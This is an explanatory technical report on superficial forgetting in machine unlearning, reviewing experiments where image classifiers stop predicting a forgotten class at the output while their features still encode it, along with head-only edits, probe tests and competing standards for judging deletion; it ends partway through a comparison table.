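# Superficial forgetting in machine unlearning: when outputs forget and internal features do not

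## What unlearning is asked to do, and what superficial forgetting means

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Deleting the data from storage does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Part of the demand for unlearning comes from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data, and *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) interprets that right as covering the data's influence on deployed models as well as the stored records. Other reasons include licensing problems and errors found in a dataset (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026, *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*).

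An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set (the examples to remove) and a retain set (the rest). An unlearning method alters the original model, which was trained on all the data, to produce the unlearned model. The usual standard of comparison is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on only the retain set, so nothing in it can come from the forget set. Because training involves chance, such as random starting weights, two retraining runs give different networks. Dolgova and colleagues therefore state the ideal as matching the distribution of models that retraining would produce, not any single model.

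Some unlearning requests cover more than the examples listed in the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "unlearning" only for removing a behaviour that reaches beyond the forget set, and "untraining" for undoing the effect of the forget set. Most of the literature uses one word for both, and most of its methods began as untraining methods. Whoever carries out a request should decide early which of the two it requires, because a model retrained without the listed examples may still learn the unwanted behaviour from other data.

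Retraining is the reference for unlearning, but it can be slow. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) randomly chose 100 classes to forget from ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Retraining a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the other 900 classes took 4,666.7 minutes, a little over three days, on one RTX 4090 graphics card. The next request would require retraining again. Approximate methods avoid this by adjusting the original model to try to bring it close to the retrained one.

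### A classifier in two parts

Much of what follows depends on a simple division of the network. An image classifier of the usual kind computes

$$f(x) = W\,h(x) + b$$

where $x$ is the image. The feature extractor $h$ comprises every layer except the last, and turns the image into a vector of numbers, its features. The head is the last layer, made up of the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. $W$ has one row $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the score of that class is $w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$. These scores are the logits. A further fixed formula turns them into probabilities, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

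A model can therefore stop predicting a class either because its features no longer set that class apart or because its head no longer gives that class the top score. Lowering $b_k$ far enough is a crude way to get the second effect without changing any features, and changing only the head is enough to pass the usual tests.

### The methods that recur

The same few methods appear in most experiments.

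- Gradient ascent changes the weights so as to raise the loss on the forget set, the error that training normally drives down; NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.
- Random labelling gives each forget-set image a label drawn at random from the other classes and trains the model on those labels.
- Pseudo-labelling also trains on wrong labels, but picks for each image the class that the original model ranks highest once the forgotten classes are out of the running.
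- SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher, and trains a student to agree with it on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set.
- UNSIR generates noise that maximises the loss on the forgotten classes, trains on that noise to impair the model, and then repairs the model with retain-set images.
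- DUCK moves the features of each forget-set image towards the nearest class centre that is not its own.
- Contrastive unlearning draws the features of forget-set images in among those of retain-set images, so that the forgotten class no longer forms a group of its own.

DUCK and contrastive unlearning are designed to change the features. The other methods define their objectives on the outputs and do not specify which layers change.

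### What the usual tests measure

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set images that the model classifies correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set. Researchers compute both on the training images and on held-out test images from the same classes. When the forget set consists of whole classes, the retrained model scores 0% on the forgotten classes in both training and test images, because its training data included no images with those labels. An unlearned model that imitates it should also have 0% forget accuracy, and about the same retain accuracy as the retrained model.

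The other common test is membership inference, an attack that tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data. In Kim and colleagues' version, a small classifier learns to separate retain-set images from unseen test images by the confidence of the model's predictions. The tester then runs the classifier on the forget set, and the unlearning score rises with the share of images it labels as unseen.

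The table gives running times and training-image accuracies from Kim and colleagues, all for the same 100 forgotten ImageNet-1K classes.

| Method | Training data used | Minutes | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| Retraining | retain set | 4,666.7 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| Random labels | forget set | 24.7 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Gradient ascent | forget set | 26.7 | 1.5 | 11.4 |
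| Pseudo-labels | forget set | 30.1 | 1.0 | 79.5 |
| SalUn | forget set | 34.3 | 10.4 | 19.7 |
| SCRUB | both | 330.0 | 1.1 | 67.3 |
| Contrastive unlearning | both | 568.4 | 2.1 | 73.9 |
| DUCK | both | 913.6 | 0.9 | 74.6 |

The four methods that use only the forget set finish in 24 to 35 minutes, well over a hundred times faster than retraining. Three of them also ruin the model. After gradient ascent, for example, it classifies barely one in nine retain-set images correctly. The fourth, pseudo-labelling, performs about as well on these measures as methods that take ten to thirty times as long. Continuing to train the original model on the retain set, in the hope that it would forget the other classes, took 1,200.7 minutes and still left forget accuracy at 9.9%.

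Membership inference does not reliably identify the ruined models. Gradient ascent scored 98% on this test, close to the 99% scored by pseudo-labelling, DUCK and SCRUB, while random labelling failed with 8%. Kim and colleagues doubt that the test suits this setting, because it was designed to judge single examples rather than the removal of a class.

Methods that use only the forget set also have a limit. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same examples are removed. For example, a learner might separate two groups of numbers by a cut-off and keep only the data point at the boundary. If that point has to be removed, the new cut-off depends on the next point along, but the trained model does not record where that point was. The result does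 not rule out forget-only unlearning for every learner, but it means that the quick methods in the table may lack some of the information that retraining would use.

### Superficial forgetting

Accuracy and membership inference both depend on the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues call forgetting superficial when a model passes these output-level tests but its features still carry much of what it was supposed to lose. On their account, the forgetting happens only in the final classifier, and the forgotten classes remain linearly separable in the layers beneath it, meaning that a flat boundary in feature space can still separate them from the rest. Superficial forgetting is therefore logit-level forgetting, which is measured on the outputs, without representation-level forgetting, which is measured on the features.

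An experiment by Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, illustrates how wide the gap can be. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network above, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They then used random labelling to make it unlearn one class, repeated this for each of the ten classes, and averaged the results. By the usual tests, the unlearning succeeded. Forget accuracy on test images fell from 93.98% to 0.00%, while retain accuracy fell by only about a point, to 92.93%, so at this scale the method does none of the harm that it did on ImageNet-1K.

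The experimenters then froze the feature extractor and replaced the head with a linear probe, a new classifier trained on the features of images from all ten classes with their true labels. The probe correctly classified 92.49% of test images from the forgotten class, almost as many as the original model had.

The same probe reached 77.35% on a model retrained without any images of the class, because features learned from nine kinds of object are also quite good at picking out a tenth. If retraining is the standard, the sign of incomplete unlearning is the 15-point difference between the two probe results, so the 92% figure does not mean that 92% of the knowledge remains. Whether retraining should be the standard is disputed.

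The gap matters in practice because a model rarely stays unchanged after unlearning. As Dolgova and colleagues point out, its owner may later train it on new data or adapt it to another task, and an attacker may try to make it relearn what it unlearned. Each of these can attach a new or altered head to the old features.

### The same words in work on language models

Some papers on language models use "superficial forgetting" in a different sense. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) define it as suppressing one phrasing of a response while phrasings with the same meaning survive. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 40 unsafe prompts, each paired with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They trained on these responses in six orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two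 compliant wordings. Only the targeted wording became less likely in four of the orders, while both compliant wordings did in the other two.

Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can depend on the language of the question as well as its phrasing. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English was tested on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. It met the benchmark's forgetting criterion when the questions were in English, Spanish, Italian or Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when they were in Hindi written in its own script.

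These are gaps between one output and another, and they can be found without looking inside the model. Lee and colleagues use "superficial forgetting" to mean a gap between outputs and features, and this report uses the term that way from here on. A language model could suppress every wording of a fact in every language and still hold the fact in its internal activations, so passing a paraphrase test does not show that the fact is gone from its features.

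### Whole classes and single examples

Nearly all the evidence on features comes from class-wise unlearning of images, where the forget set is every example of one or more classes. Gao and colleagues say they chose it because the labels make it easy to measure success by accuracy.

Unlearning is harder to check when the request covers single examples. Suppose the request is to forget one photograph of a cat out of several thousand. A model retrained without it will most likely still classify it as a cat, because it learned to recognize cats from the others, so a forget accuracy of zero would be a sign of damage. Comparing features is also difficult. Kim and colleagues expect that removing one data point will hardly change the model's features as a whole, and that centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models' features arrange the same inputs, is too coarse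 to detect the change. Membership inference can test single examples, but it relies on the model's outputs, so it cannot show what the features retain.

This limits how far the findings apply in practice. A privacy request typically covers one person's records, which make up a whole class only in special cases, such as a face recogniser with one class per person. Removing a product line or a category of banned images is much closer to what the experiments test.

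## How a change to the final layer alone passes the usual tests

The quickest way to bring forget accuracy to zero is to change a single number, the bias $b_k$. If an engineer lowers it until class $k$ scores below some other class on every image, the model never predicts class $k$ again. This leaves the features and the other classes' scores unchanged, so retain accuracy cannot fall. It may rise a little, because a retain-set image that the model used to mistake for class $k$ now gets the class with the next-highest score, which is sometimes right.

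Reversing the weight row, so that $w_k$ becomes $-w_k$, has much the same effect. Images of class $k$ used to score high because their features point roughly the same way as $w_k$, so the reversal gives them a strongly negative score. This edit is slightly less safe because images whose features point away from $w_k$ now get a positive score for class $k$. Whether that does any harm depends on how the classes are arranged in feature space.

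Ordinary unlearning methods often make a change similar to the bias edit. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) compares several of them, including gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn, on a five-layer network that had to forget the cat class of CIFAR-10. Existing methods often made the bias of the cat class strongly negative.

### Neural collapse

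To predict what unlearning will do to the head, it helps to know how the features of a well-trained classifier are arranged. Late in training, when the training error is close to zero, they tend towards a regular pattern called neural collapse, which has four properties:

- The features of all training images in a class gather at one point, the class mean $\mu_k$.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and lie at equal angles, as far apart as possible. If there are $K$ classes and each mean has length 1, the inner product of any two is $-1/(K-1)$, and all of them add up to zero.
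- Each row of the head points in the same direction as the mean of its class.
- The head makes the same predictions as a nearest-centre rule, which gives an image the class whose mean is closest to its features.

Given this pattern, reversing the row for one class in a ten-class model does not change the predictions for images from the other classes. Each of those images scores 1/9 for the class with the reversed row and 1 for its own class. The reversal does harm only when there are two classes, because the two scores are then equal.

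Real networks only approach this pattern, and test images scatter more than training images. The pattern is still regular enough to keep the algebra of unlearning short.

### What gradient ascent does to the head

Gao and colleagues used neural collapse to derive the head that results from the NegGrad objective, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the original model has reached neural collapse, that the head has no bias, and that the class means stay fixed during unlearning. Because of the last assumption, the proposition shows what happens to the head if the features stay fixed, but not that they will stay fixed.

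Let $\ell_i$ be the usual classification loss on the mean of class $i$, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class $i$ there. To forget class $k$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} \ell_i \;-\; \ell_k \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

The minus sign in front of $\ell_k$ turns gradient descent on the objective into gradient ascent on $\ell_k$. The last term penalises large weights, which would otherwise grow without limit because $\ell_k$ has no upper bound.

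At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w_k$ is zero. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on the mean of class $k$, and let $q$ be the probability that it gives to class $k$ on the mean of a retained class. By symmetry, $q$ is the same for every retained class. The means of the retained classes add up to $-\mu_k$, so everything in the derivative lies along one direction:

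$$\lambda w_k = -\left(1 - p - \frac{q}{K-1}\right)\mu_k .$$

Once gradient ascent has made $p$ small, the bracket is positive, and the row for the forgotten class points directly away from that class's mean. Gao and colleagues write this row as $w_k = -(1-\gamma)\mu_k$. Each retained row becomes proportional to $\alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k$, where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The small $\beta\mu_k$ term appears because raising every other class's score on the forgotten images is one way to raise the loss on them. They add that a similar argument holds for random labelling.

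Corollary 1 follows because a training image of class $k$ has features equal to $\mu_k$, and the cosine between $\mu_k$ and the reversed row is $-1$, the lowest possible value. Every other row has a higher cosine with $\mu_k$. If the model predicts the class whose row has the largest cosine with the features, it never predicts class $k$ for these images, so forget accuracy on the training set is zero.

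### A worked example with three classes

Take three classes whose means $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of $-1/2$. In the original model, the rows of the head are the means themselves. To forget class 1, change the head to

$$w_1 = -0.5\,m_1, \qquad w_2 = 0.9\,m_2 + 0.1\,m_1, \qquad w_3 = 0.9\,m_3 + 0.1\,m_1 .$$

These rows have the form the proposition gives. For instance, the score of class 2 on a class-1 image is $0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.35$. The table lists the scores for classes 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

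| Image from | Original head | Edited head | Prediction after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.35, −0.35) | 2 or 3 (a tie) |
| Class 2 | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.25, 0.85, −0.5) | 2 |
| Class 3 | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0.25, −0.5, 0.85) | 3 |

Forget accuracy is zero and retain accuracy is perfect, but class 1 is exactly as easy to recognise from the features as before. A new head with rows $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ again gives class-1 images the scores (1, −0.5, −0.5) and classifies them all correctly.

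The corollary has to specify prediction by cosine because an ordinary head picks the highest score, which depends on the lengths of the rows as well as their directions. In the example, suppose $w_1$ were $-0.1\,m_1$, which the proposition's ranges allow. A class-1 image would then score −0.1 for class 1 and −0.35 for the other two, so an ordinary head would still classify it correctly, even though $w_1$ points in the opposite direction to $m_1$. To reach zero forget accuracy, an ordinary classifier therefore needs a reversed row that is long enough, or a lower bias for class 1.

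### Running the same methods on the head only

The proposition predicts that unlearning should do just as well on the usual tests when only the head can change. Gao and colleagues checked this by running each method twice, once on the whole network and once with the feature extractor frozen. Each cell below gives retain accuracy, then forget accuracy, on test images, in percent, averaged over several choices of the classes to forget. Fine-tuning means ordinary further training on the retain set.

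| Method | CIFAR-10, one class, whole network | CIFAR-10, one class, head only | CIFAR-100, ten classes, whole network | CIFAR-100, ten classes, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.26 / 47.67 | 93.20 / 0.00 | 74.53 / 64.96 | 73.51 / 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 / 0.00 | 93.08 / 0.00 | 70.80 / 0.28 | 66.85 / 0.00 |
| Random labels | 92.93 / 0.00 | 93.39 / 0.00 | 72.19 / 0.00 | 74.09 / 2.32 |
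| SalUn | 93.19 / 0.00 | 93.38 / 0.00 | 72.92 / 0.06 | 73.98 / 4.18 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 / 0.00 | 93.12 / 0.00 | 74.56 / 0.32 | 74.01 / 0.00 |
| UNSIR | 91.84 / 0.48 | 94.48 / 0.00 | 73.58 / 14.58 | 74.27 / 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the head-only runs are at least as good as the full-network runs for every unlearning method in the table. With random labels, both versions reach 0.00% forget accuracy, and the head-only version keeps slightly more retain accuracy (93.39% against 92.93%), although this difference is smaller than the variation between forgotten classes. After fine-tuning on the retain set, the full-network version still classified nearly half of the forgotten class's test images correctly, while the head-only version classified none of them correctly.

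Head-only unlearning does worse in some cases, mostly on CIFAR-100. With ten classes to forget, head-only NegGrad+ lost about four more points of retain accuracy than the full version, and its results varied widely with the choice of classes. Head-only random labels and SalUn still classified a few percent of the forgotten images correctly. When SCRUB had to forget a single CIFAR-100 class, the head-only version still classified 5.00% of the forgotten images correctly on average, against 0.20% for the full version. The head-only figure had a standard deviation of 9 points, so the failure must have been concentrated in some of the classes. A tester who looked only at accuracy would still pass most of the head-only models.

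### Do full-network methods end up near a head edit?

A head edit is enough to pass the usual tests, but methods that can change every layer may not end up making one. Gao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the distance between the direction of each head row and the direction of its class mean. The distance is 0 when the two directions agree and 2 when they are opposite. In the three-class example, it is 2 for the forgotten class and about 0.1 for the others. In the real CIFAR-10 networks, the rows of the retained classes also stayed close to their means, while the row of the forgotten class moved well away from its own. Gao and colleagues call this feature–classifier misalignment.

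In one run, random labelling made a network forget the airplane class. Forget accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few iterations, but the accuracy of a linear probe and of the nearest-centre rule stayed nearly constant to the end.

The first gradient step partly explains this speed. When an airplane image carries a wrong label, gradient descent moves the airplane row by an amount proportional to $-p\,h(x)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "airplane". At the start, $p$ is close to 1 and all the airplane images have nearly the same features, so they all push the row in the same direction, away from the class mean. Retain-set images barely move the row, because the model gives them almost no probability of being airplanes.

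The description fits some methods better than others. On CIFAR-10, the linear probe's accuracy on the forgotten class was about 92% after both SalUn and random labelling, but 67% after NegGrad+, below the retrained model's 77%. NegGrad+ changed the features as well as the head. It is the method closest to the objective in the proposition, so the assumption of fixed class means fails in the case it was meant to describe.

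Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet-1K, again with 100 forgotten classes. For each method, they trained one model with all layers free to change and another with only the last layer free. They compared the two models' features by CKA. To compare accuracies, they measured how close each model came to the retrained model on four sets (forget and retain images, each from the training and test data) and multiplied the four results into one score. The methods that passed the accuracy tests generally produced two models with very similar features and only a small gap in the accuracy score. Training only the last layer leaves the original model's features unchanged, so the fully trained models had also kept features much like the original's.

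Two things weaken that evidence somewhat. When the forgotten classes are a random tenth of ImageNet-1K, the retrained model's features are also quite similar to the original's, so high similarity is partly expected. And the methods that ruined retain accuracy at this scale (gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn) produced features that resembled neither the original model's nor the retrained model's. Random labelling therefore gives a result close to a head edit on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet-1K, at least in the version that trains only on the forget set.

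### Why membership inference does not catch it

Membership inference usually relies on the model's confidence, which a head edit changes. In the three-class example, converting the scores to probabilities gives a class-1 image a top probability of 0.69 with the original head and 0.35 after the edit, when a class-2 image gets 0.55. A model that is unsure between the remaining classes looks like one that was never trained on the image, so an attack based on confidence will tend to label the image as unseen.

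*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called "head distillation" to exploit this weakness. It freezes the feature extractor of a ResNet-18 and trains only the final layer to match the original model's output with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. This gives the forgotten class zero probability and redistributes its share among the other classes in proportion to their original probabilities.

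On CIFAR-10, with one class to forget, head distillation took 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times faster than the competing methods, which included fine-tuning, random labelling, gradient ascent and SalUn. All of them reached 0% forget accuracy. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on membership inference and second closest on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. By these tests, a model that kept all of the original's features was therefore more like the retrained model than most of the models whose features had changed.

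Neural collapse helps to explain why changing only the final layer can be enough to pass these tests. The $K$ class means of a collapsed network form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four), and a linear head with biases can assign any list of scores to each corner, independently of the others. Some head on top of the original features can therefore reproduce the retrained model's average outputs for each class. But it cannot reproduce variation within a class. A retrained model may classify some cats as dogs and others as deer, but if all the cats have the same features, any head gives them the same scores. In real networks, features do vary within a class, so a head may be able to imitate some of this variation too.

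The ImageNet-1K results show the same weakness at a larger scale. Pseudo-labelling scored 99% on membership inference, close to the retrained model's 100%. To see how much the unlearned model's features had changed, Kim and colleagues used them to classify Office-Home, a separate collection of pictures of everyday objects. They gave each picture the majority label among the five pictures with the most similar features. Accuracy was 80.3% with the features of both the original model and the pseudo-labelled one, and 77.3% with those of the retrained model.

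Anyone auditing an unlearning request can make a control model by freezing the feature extractor and training only the final layer to stop predicting the forgotten class. If this control passes the planned tests, those tests cannot show whether another model's features still encode the class.

### Is the head the easiest path?

It is less clear why training should end near a head edit when better solutions exist. Kim and colleagues propose that this is shortcut learning, in which training finds the easiest solution that satisfies the loss and misses the one its designers intended. Changing the weights of one linear layer is simpler than reorganising everything beneath it, and either change can satisfy a loss defined on the outputs. The head-only experiments show that the shortcut exists, and the misalignment shows that some methods end near it, but neither shows that ease is the reason, so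 the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Kim and colleagues repeated pseudo-labelling with Nesterov momentum, a standard technique for speeding up gradient descent, to see whether a different path through the weights would lead to different features. Accuracy and similarity to the retrained model hardly changed. The choice of momentum is therefore an unlikely cause, but the rest of the hypothesis remains untested.

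More direct evidence comes from the gradients. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) found that about 92% of the squared size of the forget set's gradient lay in the late layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That fits the idea of an easy path, since gradient descent changes weights most where the gradient is large. It also explains why the forgotten class was equally recoverable from the features when SalUn's selection of weights was replaced with a random choice of equally many, or when all the weights were updated.

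However, much of the change behind the 92% figure may take place inside the feature extractor, because "late layers" here includes the last of the network's four main stages as well as the head. That stage also holds about three-quarters of the weights in a ResNet-18, and a sum over more weights tends to be larger for that reason alone.

Habbati and colleagues then froze the last stage and the head, so unlearning could change only the earlier layers. The model could still forget at the output, but the forgotten class remained linearly separable in the features. This counts against the simplest version of the shortcut hypothesis. If training left the features intact only because the head was easier to change, freezing the head should have forced it to remove the class from the features. A likely explanation is that the earlier layers can shift the forgotten images as a group, far enough for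 the frozen head to misclassify them, without breaking up the group. That would be enough to satisfy the loss, which rewards wrong answers.

To guard against superficial forgetting, an unlearning method needs a loss that depends on the features themselves, because freezing the final layers is not enough. The loss depends on the features when, for example, each row of the final layer's weight matrix is tied to the mean feature vector of its class.

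### When deleting one feature would damage another

Training may also suppress a feature because removing it would harm something the model has to keep. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough for them to follow every contribution. Its input is a list of 16 numbers, each of which is zero nine times out of ten. An encoder squeezes the list into four hidden numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original list:

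$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With 16 features in four dimensions, some have to share directions. In the main experiment the researchers placed two of them, A and B, at opposite ends of the same axis, and then trained the network to stop reporting B while continuing to report the rest.

Removing B's direction from the hidden state also removed A's and more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Training only the decoder and its biases to suppress B left the error on A unchanged. When two features share an axis like this, only suppression at the output, of these edits, suppresses one without harming the other.

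Restoring a single number, the B output's old bias, partly revived the suppressed output. The researchers measured detection as the probability that an input containing B gets a higher B output than an input without it, so 0.5 is chance. The average over 100 networks was 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 after the bias was restored. A comparable group of networks had scored 0.853 before suppression. The B signal had still been reaching the output, but the lowered bias kept it below the ReLU threshold.

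A larger output alone would not have shown recovery. When the researchers removed the ReLU and took the absolute value of the B score, the output rose, but detection fell to 0.159. Inputs with A alone now produced larger "B" outputs than inputs with B. A test of whether a forgotten class can be revived therefore also needs images from outside the class.

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The encoder was frozen during suppression, so training could not have removed B from the hidden state. As Samanta and colleagues note, B's survival there therefore doesn't show what training would do if the encoder could change. The experiment does show that a bias change can hide a usable signal, and that undoing the change recovers it selectively.

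When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, the outcome reversed. The length of B's direction in the encoder shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, a linear probe's score on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the old bias no longer helped. So a network that is free to change its features does not always forget by changing the final layer alone. Some information about B remained, since a more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected it with a score of 0.722, but a little noise in the hidden state reduced that score to chance.

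Training the other outputs caused most of the shrinkage. Starting from suppressed networks, the researchers trained only the 15 outputs other than B. When B still appeared in the inputs, its direction shrank to a length of 0.0025, because B was unrelated to the other features and only disturbed their reconstruction. When they set B to zero in every input, its direction kept its full length of 0.2000, because an input that is always zero produces no gradient for its own weights.

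Class-wise unlearning seems closer to the run with B set to zero. The retain set contains no images of the forgotten class, so training on it has little direct effect on features specific to that class. The comparison is loose, because images of different classes share edges and textures while the toy model's inputs are independent numbers. Shared directions also favor suppression less strongly in a small classifier than in the toy model. In a collapsed network with ten classes, removing the direction of one class mean would leave each of the other means with almost 99% of its squared length, so the network could delete the class with little effect on the rest.

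## Choosing the standard that the features should meet

The CIFAR-10 experiment showed that a probe can recognise a forgotten class even from a retrained model's features, so a successful probe does not by itself prove that unlearning failed. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison with larger forget sets on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. The table gives a linear probe's percentage accuracy on test images from the forgotten classes, averaged over several choices of those classes.

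| Dataset | Classes forgotten | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.02 | 77.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.00 | 67.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.00 | 85.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.90 | 60.94 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 60.80 | 46.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 66.08 | 30.36 |

The results for the retrained models differed widely between classes. With one class forgotten, their standard deviation was 4.55 points over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 5.89 points over five classes of CIFAR-100, and 16.88 points over five classes of Tiny-ImageNet. An auditor therefore needs the retrained figure for the forgotten class rather than the average.

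For a single CIFAR-100 class, the probe did better on the retrained model than on the original, whose results had a standard deviation of 11.64 points. This is possibly because the original model's training images were clustered tightly around their class means, so a probe trained on them learned little about how test images scatter. The retrained model was trained on none of the forgotten class's images, so that class's training and test images scatter about equally widely, and the probe would draw a wider boundary around the class. The probe also classified slightly fewer test images from the retained classes correctly than the retrained model's own head did (74.09% against 76.01%), which fits this explanation.

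Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, tested retrained models in 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. In a CIFAR-100 example with a ResNet-18, a linear probe recognised 75.50% of the forgotten-class test images from the retrained model's features. It recognised 4.61% from the features of a network with random weights. Guessing among 100 classes would give about 1%, so the architecture accounts for a little of the 75.50% and training on the other classes accounts for nearly all the rest.

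They also found that recovery rises with accuracy. In the 36 settings they plotted, the forgotten classes were easier to recognise after retraining when the original model's features did better on the retained classes. Some of this could come from the datasets, since an easy dataset would raise both numbers. But recovery also rose as the model became more accurate during retraining, with the dataset unchanged.

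### Why features separate classes absent from training

To tell dogs from deer and trucks, a network has to develop features for fur, legs, wheels and outlines. Images of cats activate these features in their own combination, and a linear probe can use that combination to identify cats as long as it is consistent.

A network trained without cats might have a single feature $x$ that is near −1 for dogs, near 1 for deer and near 0 for cats. A new linear head can then identify cats without the network having to learn a cat feature. If the head gives dogs the score $-x$, deer the score $x$ and cats the constant score 0.5, cats get the highest score whenever $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

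The results for larger forget sets fit this account. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five related classes. When Gao and colleagues removed one class, the other four in its group stayed in the training data. Removing ten classes took out two whole groups, and recovery from the retrained model fell from 85.20% to 60.94%. The missing related classes may not explain the whole drop, because the ten-class probe also had to tell the forgotten classes apart from one another.

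Retraining removed more in tasks where a model must also locate objects, though much could still be recovered. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, Cai and colleagues removed five categories and trained new classifiers on the features. For segmentation, which labels every pixel, the predicted and true regions of the forgotten categories overlapped by 67.56% with the original model's features and 42.26% with the retrained model's.

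### Three standards

Since even retraining leaves the class readable, a request needs a stated standard before anyone can say whether the features meet it.

**Retrain equivalence** requires the unlearned model to match the retrained model. It suits requests about the influence of data, such as when a person withdraws photographs or a licence expires. Yu and colleagues define it on predictions, requiring the average squared distance between the two models' outputs on a test set to stay within a chosen tolerance. Applied to features, it means the forgotten class should be about as readable in the unlearned model as in the retrained one. For one CIFAR-10 class, the retrained model's probe result is 77%, so a result well below 77% also fails the standard. Gao and colleagues call retraining the gold standard but count a probe result below the retrained model's as an improvement, so in practice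 they apply a different standard.

**Knowledge deletion** requires that no newly trained classifier can recognise the forgotten classes from the features. Cai and colleagues developed their version for services that keep a model private and release its features. Their example is a face service that deletes a person on request but keeps releasing face features. Anyone with photographs of that person can train a classifier on the features and identify the person. Formally, no classifier in a given family may recognise more than a share $\gamma$ (the tolerance) of the forgotten-class test images. A separate condition, undetectability, requires that no detector in a given family do much better than chance at telling forgotten-class images from retained ones.

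Retraining a face model without a person's images does not necessarily make that person unrecognisable, because good face features are meant to distinguish faces the model has never seen. A service that releases these features could make everyone unrecognisable by releasing the same vector for every image, but the features would then be useless. Cai and colleagues therefore also require that the features still work for the retained classes and for new tasks. Their method, ERASE, tries to meet both requirements by moving the features of forgotten classes onto those of retained ones.

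**Agreement under later training** requires the unlearned model to keep matching the retrained one when both receive the same further training. This matters to any owner who plans to continue training the model, including for further deletion requests. Dolgova and colleagues show why matching the retrained model's current predictions is not enough to meet this standard.

Suppose that two models give identical logits on a set of images, and that both then take one gradient step on the head alone, using image $x_i$. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $g_i$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which is the same for both models because their logits agree. With subscripts $u$ and $r$ for the unlearned and retrained models, their logits on another image $x_j$ now differ by

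$$\eta\, g_i\left[\,h_u(x_i)\cdot h_u(x_j) - h_r(x_i)\cdot h_r(x_j)\,\right].$$

For example, suppose the retrained model has a single feature equal to 1 and a head weight of 2, while the unlearned model has a feature equal to 2 and a head weight of 1. Both output 2. After one training step on the same image, the unlearned model's output has moved four times as far as the retrained model's.

The two models will still agree after a training step, whichever image they train on, only if the inner product of features for every pair of images is the same in both models. If it is, the same argument applies to the next step, so the models keep agreeing however long their heads train. The features themselves can differ, since rotating all of them together leaves every inner product unchanged.

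Unlearning can substantially damage features that retraining would have kept. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes from ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, and then trained new heads to classify 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 90.29% with the retrained model's features, 89.71% with the original model's and 75.46% with those of a model unlearned by random labelling. A test on the forgotten classes alone could miss this damage.

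A model can meet one standard and fail another. The table applies the standards to three models that must forget one CIFAR-10 class. Retrain equivalence is judged on predictions, as Yu and colleagues define it.

| Model | Retrain equivalence of predictions | Knowledge deletion | Agreement under later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features with an edited head | roughly met | failed: a probe reaches 94% | failed |
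| Retrained model | met | failed: a probe reaches 77% | met |
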